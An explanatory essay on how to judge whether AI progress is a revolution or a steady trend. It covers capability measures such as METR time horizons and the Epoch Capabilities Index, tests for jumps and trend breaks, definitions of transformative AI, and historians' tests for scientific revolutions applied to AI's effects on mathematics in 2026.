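# How to decide whether AI progress is a revolution or a steady trend

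## What a steady trend is and what a revolution would change

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as translating a document, finding a fault in a program or proving a theorem. Its best-known products today are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write text and computer code and, with the right tools, take actions on a computer. These models have improved quickly for years. Researchers, investors and officials disagree about whether the improvement is a revolution or a steady trend continuing, partly because "revolution" can refer to at least three different claims.

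Some people who call AI progress a revolution may mean that AI is now improving faster than before. Others may mean that a particular field, such as programming or mathematics, now works differently. Many mean a change in jobs, incomes and institutions across society, like the one the industrial revolution brought. Writers often call AI with such effects "transformative AI", though they differ on how large the effects must be. Each of these claims can be true without the others, so they need different evidence.

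### Claims that come apart

Society can change while technical progress keeps an even pace. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* traces the boom in personal computing to Moore's Law, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore's observation that the density of components on a chip doubled at a regular interval. The pattern held for more than 50 years, and decades of doubling at the same rate were enough to bring chips into offices and homes.

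Progress on a measure has also sped up while hardly anyone's work changed. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points to a reading comprehension test on which AI scores rose sharply after 2016, though nothing in the earlier data suggested they would. By 2018 language models beat humans on such a test but were still useless for most tasks.

AI research is one field where the work itself is now changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI describes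 humans as still central. Researchers there clearly work differently from a year ago. But that could be true whether AI progress in general was speeding up or continuing at the same pace, and the evidence covers only one company's staff.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data of this sort to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate the length of the tasks AI can finish in real research, and that the gap widens every month. If Naam is right, even a clear acceleration on a benchmark is weak evidence about how people work.

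A change in society without a change in any field's work is harder to picture. The closest example is the spending by AI companies, which have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers and chips. Sums that large can move stock markets and national investment figures before any profession changes how it works.

### How progress gets a number

Any claim about the rate of progress needs a measure, and most measures start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the technology, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score zero, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Models now pass through the range in between quickly. Researchers then call the benchmark "saturated" and write a harder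 one, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gets round this by measuring easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, which shows the model's chance of success falling for tasks that take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task duration at which the curve crosses 50%.

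A two-hour time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it works alone. The model usually finishes far sooner than a person would. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs in the economy, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can check the answers, and the people METR times start each task with little context, much as a new hire would. A 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task, either. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. METR also reports the horizon at 80% success, which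 is much shorter but has grown in a very similar way.

The individual figures are rough. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a margin from 170 to 729. The growth rate is less sensitive to error than the figures it comes from. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's doesn't change. An error that grew with the difficulty of the task could change that ratio, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks.

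The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground by joining many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method on a single formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, each further unit of capability raises the score to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, so a gain of seven points near the top of a test represents the same increase in capability as a gain of 23 points in the middle. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes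 that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale, so even models that share no benchmark can be compared.

Epoch AI sets the published ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and they depend on assumptions. The strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The spacing of the scale also depends on the S-curve its designers chose. Another curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so a slight bend in an ECI trend could come from the choice of curve.

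### Fast is not the same as accelerating

Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 7 months, about the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025. A year contains 12/7 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/7}$, about 3.3, each year. It reaches 3.3 hours after one year, 10.8 hours after two, and 35 hours after three.

Measured in hours, the gains grow each year, from 2.3 in the first to 7.5 in the second and nearly 25 in the third. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the line bends upward and looks like a takeoff. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same numbers make a straight line, because every year brings the same 1.71 doublings. This is a steady trend, meaning progress that continues at its earlier rate on a stated scale. Unless the scale is stated, the phrase has no definite meaning, because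 the same data are steady on the logarithmic axis and accelerating on the linear one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That makes 3.33 doublings a year, or tenfold growth. This is extremely fast, but it would still be a steady trend if the horizon had always grown at that rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress on a stated measure. Here, the break is the drop in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6, which nearly doubles the number of doublings per year.

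The ECI already behaves like a logarithmic scale. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a time horizon that doubles every 7 months corresponds to a gain of about 8.6 ECI points a year, which is a straight and fairly gentle line on an ordinary chart. Readers can therefore get opposite impressions of the same models from an ECI chart and from a chart of time horizons in hours on a linear scale.

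Steady progress can also overturn a field's working habits once a tool becomes good enough to be useful. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 7 months, it takes about four years to grow from four minutes to eight hours. After three years it is still about two hours and twenty minutes. A manager who assigns work in day-long tasks would see little use for the models until the fourth year, and might then believe that something had suddenly changed.

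### A jump and a change of slope

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope. A discontinuity is a one-off jump above the earlier trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. The table shows time horizons, in hours, for an imaginary series of models. The jump in the third column equals one year of earlier progress.

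| Years from start | Steady: doubles every 7 months | Jump at year 1, then the old rate | Break at year 1: doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 35 | 33 |
| 3 | 35 | 116 | 333 |

A year after the event, the jump and the break give almost the same result, 35 hours and 33 hours, so no one could tell from that measurement alone which had happened. Two years after the event, the results differ almost threefold.

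AI progress can include both a sudden jump and a faster trend. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early example o1 (2024), are language models trained to work through a problem step by step and to make good use of extra computing power in doing so (Fox, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, these models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

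Anthropic's Mythos model revived the same argument in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi grants that, based on the public models alone, Mythos could have been a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Zvi thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the climb.

### The world and the forecast

The rate of improvement, the share of tasks that agents complete and the output of an economy are facts about the world. But people also call something a revolution because it surprised them, and surprise depends on what they expected. Here, surprise means the gap between an outcome and a forecast recorded beforehand.

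The same finding can surprise people by very different amounts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi had expected something like this result and changed few of his opinions.

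A steady trend can also surprise people. If the horizon doubles every 7 months and has just grown from 1 hour to 3.3 in a year, a forecaster who adds the same 2.3 hours for the following year will predict 5.6 hours. The actual figure will be 10.8, though the doubling time hasn't changed. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a missed forecast. Its author, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on January 14 and by the next month thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. The miss could mean that progress had accelerated, but it could equally mean that the forecaster had set the rate too low to begin with, and only measurements can show which.

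Measurements also depend on choices. METR's doubling time is 196 days if the count starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Anyone who chooses the baseline, meaning the earlier period and rate to compare with the present, after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict they want. The first step is therefore to set the threshold by specifying which of the three claims is in question, the measure, the baseline and how large a change would count. The second is to test each kind of evidence separately, including capability trends, forecasts, use, economic data and the conduct of investors and governments. The last is to combine the results, because strong evidence about the rate of progress cannot make up for missing evidence about society.

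## How large a change counts as a revolution

People set very different thresholds for a revolution. Some historians of science would count a new way of thinking among a hundred specialists, while some funders of AI work reserve their strongest term for a change as large as the industrial revolution.

### Three levels of transformation

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares technological changes by their breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and their extremity (how large they are for their time). It proposes three levels, all of which require "practically irreversible" change.

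| Level | What must change | Past example | What could satisfy it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector of society | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Surveillance that permanently alters policing and state power |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Wide use, with a rise in productivity across the economy |
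| Radically transformative | The same, plus radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

The top level is much rarer than the middle one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Robert Ayres, who counted five technological transformations since 1770. The first two make up the industrial revolution. The later three brought electricity, mass production and the internet, among other things, but none matched the industrial revolution.

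Change doesn't have to move through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading to a broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical change could arrive without smaller ones beforehand as a warning. Modest effects today are therefore weak evidence against large effects later.

Their definitions also cover any technology with the *potential* to cause such changes, because nobody can be sure of the effects in advance. That suits people planning for the future, but anyone judging whether a revolution has already happened has to drop the word "potential". Otherwise, AI could qualify based on a forecast alone.

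### Comparable to the industrial revolution

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, set the most demanding threshold when he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His definition matches the top level in the table, although the table uses the name "transformative AI" for the middle level.

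In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it, probably in part because people often speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" and usually mean something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" implied by the popular phrase.

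The charts let us rank events by how much they changed the six measures. If AI changed them only as much as a world war did, its effect would not be "comparable" to the industrial revolution's. But Muehlhauser gives no cut-off, so it's unclear whether a bend half as large as the industrial revolution's would qualify, or whether all six measures would have to move.

The six charted lines also confirm a revolution late. Muehlhauser notes that developments by 1810 may have all but guaranteed the industrial revolution's eventual impact, but most of that impact came afterward, so up-to-date charts in 1810 would have shown only a small part of it. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was about when such AI would exist, so it could come true while all six lines still looked ordinary.

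Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that Karnofsky's definition is more specific than some others but still ambiguous. They ask what would count as "radical" in Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition, advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Michael Horowitz's definition places transformative AI somewhere between a narrow task, such as playing a video game, and superintelligence, and they ask what lies in that gap. They criticize these definitions as vague, but Dafoe's is also close to circular, because it describes how large the transformation must be only as "radical".

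Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone only partly solve this problem. Their top level requires "radical changes" to measures of human progress, and they explain how large those changes must be by comparing them to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Referring to measures does help, because two people who disagree can at least look at the same data.

### Whether anyone can watch a change become irreversible

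Practical irreversibility looks like a firmer test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change irreversible if its effects last, undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. In practice, this means no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Their footnote limits this to changes that are no longer ongoing, so strictly nobody can apply the test while a change is happening.

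An observer can still estimate how disruptive a reversal would be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reason this way about electricity, arguing that removing it today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life because healthcare and international trade depend on it. For AI, the observer can imagine that the models disappeared next week and work out which activities would stop and how long people would need to return to their old methods. At a company whose researchers worked without capable agents a year or two ago, work would slow sharply, but most of the staff would still know how to do it. The disruption would grow as the company hired people who had never worked without agents.

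A change can be hard to reverse without being large, however. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of a locked-in technology is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and has survived even though many people now think the layout is poor. Replacing it would be very hard, yet few people would call QWERTY a revolution. Irreversibility can rule out fads, but the size of a change still depends on its breadth and extremity.

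### Revolutions inside a field

Muehlhauser's list of events that fall short of the industrial revolution includes the Scientific Revolution, the rise of modern science from Copernicus to Newton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), the historian Herbert Butterfield thought it outshone everything since the rise of Christianity. The two views are compatible because Muehlhauser was charting human power and well-being, while Butterfield was describing how people understand nature.

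Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, counted much smaller and more common changes as scientific revolutions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that researchers spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they share an understanding of their subject, a list of questions worth asking and a standard for what counts as an answer. Eventually they run into a few problems that nobody can solve, and the field enters a crisis. They get out of it only through a revolution, a new way of thinking about the subject that then becomes the next normal science. Until the 1780s, for example, chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier explained it by oxygen, and chemists later found the old descriptions hard even to understand.

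Kuhn places revolutions in research communities because normal science consists of shared standards. One scientist with a new idea hasn't yet changed what teachers teach, what editors accept or which work wins rewards. These standards belong to specialties rather than to science as a whole. The philosopher Ian Hacking writes in *Science Turned Upside Down*, a 1986 review for The New York Review of Books, that a typical Kuhnian revolution at first involves at most a hundred or so investigators. Kuhn's examples include the invention of the battery in 1800 and the discovery of X-rays.

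By this test, AI would revolutionize a specialty only if it changed the questions researchers ask or the standards they use to judge answers. If AI produced a hundred times as many answers to the same questions, and researchers judged them by the same standards, that would still be normal science, though very fast.

Other scholars doubt that science has revolutions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes historians who looked closely at the supposed revolutionaries and found that they all relied heavily on their predecessors. Steven Shapin opened a book on the subject with the words "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution". Even so, most historians and philosophers agree that science changed faster in that period. People who see AI as a steady trend often argue the same way, tracing each breakthrough to earlier work. They are usually right about the earlier work,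 but nearly any event has predecessors, so finding them can't show that a revolution didn't happen.

### Cohen's four tests

The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen thought historians could have a working test for revolutions without first agreeing on a definition. This approach is worth trying because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes, scholars still have no adequate general theory of revolutions, in science or in politics. As Hacking explains it, people have been calling events in science revolutions since the seventeenth century, and Cohen used those past judgments as precedents for deciding what counts as one.

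Cohen's *Revolution in Science* (1985) uses four kinds of evidence to identify a revolution: the testimony of scientists at the time, later documents of the field such as textbooks, the judgment of historians, and the opinion of scientists working in the field now. Cohen counts an event as a revolution if all four support calling it one. Lavoisier's chemistry easily meets this standard, and Lavoisier personally announced a revolution.

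Hacking objected that this measures an event's reputation. To show that Quebec had a "quiet revolution" in the twentieth century, Hacking would cite the province's birth rate, which fell from nearly the highest in the world to nearly the lowest in a single generation, rather than count the people who used the phrase. The word "revolution" is justified if enough connected facts like that turn up. Otherwise, it is a journalist's exaggeration.

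Hacking gave examples of a revolution that was overlooked and a change that was wrongly called one. Around the 1790s, physicians stopped treating illness mainly as an imbalance of fluids and began to locate diseases in particular organs. Xavier Bichat, a leader of this change, seems never to have called it a revolution, and Cohen's book doesn't include it. In 1810 Humphry Davy showed that chlorine is an element, which disproved Lavoisier's theory that every acid contains oxygen. According to Hacking, people at the time called this revolutionary, but chemists and historians today rarely do.

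Cohen replied in the same magazine that a witness didn't have to be the discoverer, since years of research had found fewer than twenty scientists who announced a revolution in their own work. He also cited a witness who had called the progress in Bichat's field an "astonishing revolution". Hacking answered that this man was nine years old when Bichat died. They disagreed too about whether a Harvard professor's 1816 lecture had described Davy's work as a revolution. The test was supposed to avoid arguments over definitions, but it led to arguments over who counts as a contemporary and which words count as testimony.

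Besides testimony, Cohen looked for a substantial change in a science's practices, techniques, theories and investigations. Cohen used this test for cases before the seventeenth century, when nobody used "revolution" in its modern sense. By this standard there was no revolution in Copernicus's time, because astronomy changed little until the work of Kepler and Galileo around 1610. The test is closer to what Hacking wanted, and an observer can start applying it while events are still under way.

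A test based on reputation would probably miss a change in mathematics that the mathematician Frank Quinn calls "almost invisible" even now. Quinn argues that between 1890 and 1930, mathematicians changed their basic method and began using internal rules to judge whether an argument is valid. Young mathematicians adopted the change over the objections of some of their elders, and most of the community switched within a few generations.

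### Applying the tests to mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good field in which to try Cohen's tests, because AI has recently solved some of its most famous problems and mathematicians have written a great deal about the effects. The best-known testimony is a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest honor. They published it on September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

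The medalists' central argument is that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They call the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". They also accept that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study, and expect the profession will have to adapt, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They write that whether the result is good or destructive will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

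These experts have no obvious motive to advertise AI, though they do have a profession to defend. More than 7,000 people had signed the statement within about a week. But someone could agree with its warning and sign it without believing that a revolution had taken place.

Other mathematicians come closer to saying so. Runge (2026) writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that the field may face the deepest crisis in its history, because AI systems now surpass the best humans at proving and checking results. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on open problems, and the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems from a single research area among them. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* quotes him as saying "They have annihilated my field of research" and quotes Terence Tao, also a Fields medalist, on the end of mathematics' "romantic era".

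Some writers see AI as a continuation of earlier changes in mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the idea of a valid proof has kept changing, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He calls AI "another chapter in this progression". The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Autonomization of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that AI may only be exposing modern mathematics' existing tendency to move away from concrete experience toward formal structures that machines can explore. Nguyen works for a company that sells AI, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Historians who emphasize continuity make the same argument about Copernicus and Newton.

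Cohen's witnesses are scientists, so headlines don't count. If they did, mathematics would have passed this test in April 2026, when Quanta Magazine published *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, five months before the medalists wrote their statement. One project described in the article had tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known results for 23, matched them for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

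Contemporaries agree that the change is very large but disagree about whether it is a break with the past, so AI progress partly passes this test.

The field's later documents, which would be textbooks and surveys from perhaps the 2040s, don't exist yet. They might treat the years before 2026 as a separate era or barely mention the date. Today's papers can't replace them, but they help with Cohen's extra test because they show whether mathematicians have changed how they work. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI.

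De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 papers that appeared in two areas of mathematics on the preprint server arXiv from September 14 to 18. In 53 papers (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Another eight reported only other uses, such as polishing the language, and six stated that they had used none. The remaining 85 papers (56%) had no statement about AI, so whether their authors used it is unknown.

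Among the 67 papers with a statement about AI use, 79% reported using it for mathematics, but authors who used AI had more reason to include a statement. The true share across all the papers was between 35%, if none of the papers without a statement involved such use, and 91%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. Even a 35% share means that AI had become an ordinary tool in these two areas by September.

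The difference between 35% in September and about half in November is poor evidence of growth. The counts cover different sets of papers, and "AI contributions" may include uses that De Bie put in a separate category. Disclosure practices are also changing. De Bie asked the authors for disclosure statements, and several promised to add one. The publisher Springer has told one journal's board that it will require statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. Disclosure could therefore jump in 2027 even if AI use doesn't change. A better measure would be the share of papers reporting mathematical use of AI in journals that require every author to say whether they used it.

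The judgment of historians also has to wait. Cohen wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, that the revolutionary significance of a series of changes may be visible only afterward. The opinion of scientists working now is no help yet either. For Lavoisier, those scientists are chemists living two centuries after the excitement. For the events of 2026, today's mathematicians are the contemporaries, so counting their views both as contemporary testimony and as the opinion of working scientists would use the same evidence twice.

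Kuhn's account can be applied without waiting for posterity, but it gives a less clear answer. In it, a field enters a crisis because it can't solve important problems. Mathematics has the opposite trouble, with problems being solved faster than people can absorb the solutions. The new results haven't necessarily brought new ideas. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. This suggests that the proof hasn't yet changed how mathematicians think about prime numbers.

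The standard for worthwhile work has started to change. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open conjectures. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it and about 2,000 people applied to take part, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. After talks with the opponents, the organizers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand. Mathematicians had long given the most prestige to solving open problems, and now they were negotiating over whether that should still be the aim. This looks like the unsettled stage of Kuhn's pattern, before a new normal science has formed.

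Mathematics may also be close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level, if a single academic discipline is large enough to count as a domain of society. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that even if AI progress stopped today, "mathematics could no longer be practiced the old way". That would meet part of the requirement for irreversible change. But mathematicians would still have the current models if progress stopped, and reversing the change would mean giving those up. Nearly all professional mathematicians trained without such models and could still work without them. Etingof and Gerovitch propose changing hiring and graduate training to give less weight to papers and more to discussion and oral examination. If departments adopt these changes, returning to the old system will become harder with each class of students.

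## Testing whether a capability trend has broken

The claim that AI is improving faster than before is easier to check than a claim about a whole field or society, because it is about a rate, and there are already years of measurements. To check it, an analyst chooses a measure, a scale and a baseline, fits a line or curve to the earlier data, and then tests whether the newer data depart from it by more than chance would explain. Each of those three choices can reverse the result.

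The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic shows that whether a trend has broken can depend on the measure. Until 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. That was about 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

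How far ahead of trend an advance looks depends on the curve used for the trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. No full record of the largest ships exists, so Grace compared it with British warships. If ships grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a particular date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

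The baseline matters just as much for AI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data, and nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it with 126.5. A baseline that starts with GPT-4 therefore begins with a year of almost no progress, which can make ordinary progress afterward look like acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR similarly warned in its study of Anthropic that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

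### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their own trends. The formula in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) divides the excess over the trend by the earlier yearly gain:

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - (y_{\text{old}} + r\,t)}{r}$$

Here $y_{\text{old}}$ is the last value before the jump, $y_{\text{new}}$ is the value after it, $t$ is the number of years between them, and $r$ is the earlier gain per year. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. At the earlier rate it would have reached 610, so the excess is 190 units. That is 95 years of progress at two units a year, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier growth was exponential, the analyst takes logarithms of the values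 first.

Because the formula subtracts the years that actually passed, a field that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once scores zero. AI Impacts (2019) calls a jump "substantial" at ten years and "large" at a hundred. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

Grace reported results for 37 technological trends. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Five more produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the trends before them were too unclear to make that remarkable.

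About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts deliberately picked cases that looked discontinuous, so that share isn't a base rate for technology in general, and AI Impacts describes its figures as something like an upper bound. Even in this sample, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, so a claim that AI has just made one needs strong evidence.

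A large jump in a trend is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to matter a great deal. The steamship Great Eastern went unsurpassed on many measures for about four decades, but it apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin mattered a great deal, yet it produced no jump of even ten years' progress in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

Some jumps come from the rules for setting a record. Airplanes had improved gradually since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record showed sixteen years of improvement as a single jump. Benchmarks that give no credit for partial success can produce similar jumps in AI scores, since a model may get steadily better at long tasks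 for years before it finishes one.

The formula also doesn't measure what happens after the jump. In 1987 a new material put the temperature record for superconductors 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Grace found that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to look for a trend break, but the slope still needs a separate test.

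### AlexNet and the ten-year test

*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (2026) notes that people usually tell the history of AI as a long preamble followed by a revolution that began around 2012. They have in mind AlexNet's result in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections, and it mislabeled only 16.4% of the images.

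The competition was then two years old. In 2010 the best entry got 28.2% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AI Impacts' result for AlexNet implies that the best entry of 2011 got about 25.8% wrong. The table shows the formula's results on three scales. The second counts how many times the error rate halves, and the third uses one divided by the error rate, because cutting errors from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting them from 50% to 49%.

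| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years |
| One divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years |

On the first scale, for example, 9.4 points is 3.9 years of progress at 2.4 points a year, and subtracting the year that passed leaves 2.9 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds the three results to 3, 4 and 6 years and concludes that AlexNet fails the ten-year test. The best version of AlexNet, with an error rate of 15.3%, would also fail, at about seven years on the most generous scale.

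This verdict depends on a baseline of two data points. If the best entry of 2011 had had an error rate of 27.3% instead of 25.8%, the earlier gain would have been only 0.9 points a year, and the same AlexNet result would have been an 11-year jump. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

The test also missed the change in the field's methods. In 2012 only one or two entries used deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlexNet. A year later nearly all entries did, as Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows. Such a quick change of methods across a specialty is much closer to Thomas Kuhn's idea of a revolution than a score is.

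Ten years is also an enormous amount of progress in a fast field. If METR's time horizon doubles every 7 months, it doubles about 17 times in ten years. To pass the test, a single model would have to raise the horizon from one hour to about 145,000 hours, or about 70 years of full-time work. A threshold that suits bridges and ships will almost never detect a jump in AI. It makes more sense to measure an AI jump in months or doublings and compare it with the usual scatter of models around the trend.

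### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested the slope as well as the jump, using four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index the researchers built from several mathematics benchmarks, using the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code without outside tools.

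They fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents a steady trend. Another was a line that could bend once, on whatever date fitted best. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The other five steepened smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight upturn, through quadratic, power and exponential curves, to a hyperbola.

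A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely than a straight line can, even when its extra bends fit only noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. They then added one observation, refitted the curves, predicted the remaining scores, and repeated this until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the smallest typical error over the six months after each cut-off. They had chosen six months in advance, so they couldn't pick the window that gave the most striking result.

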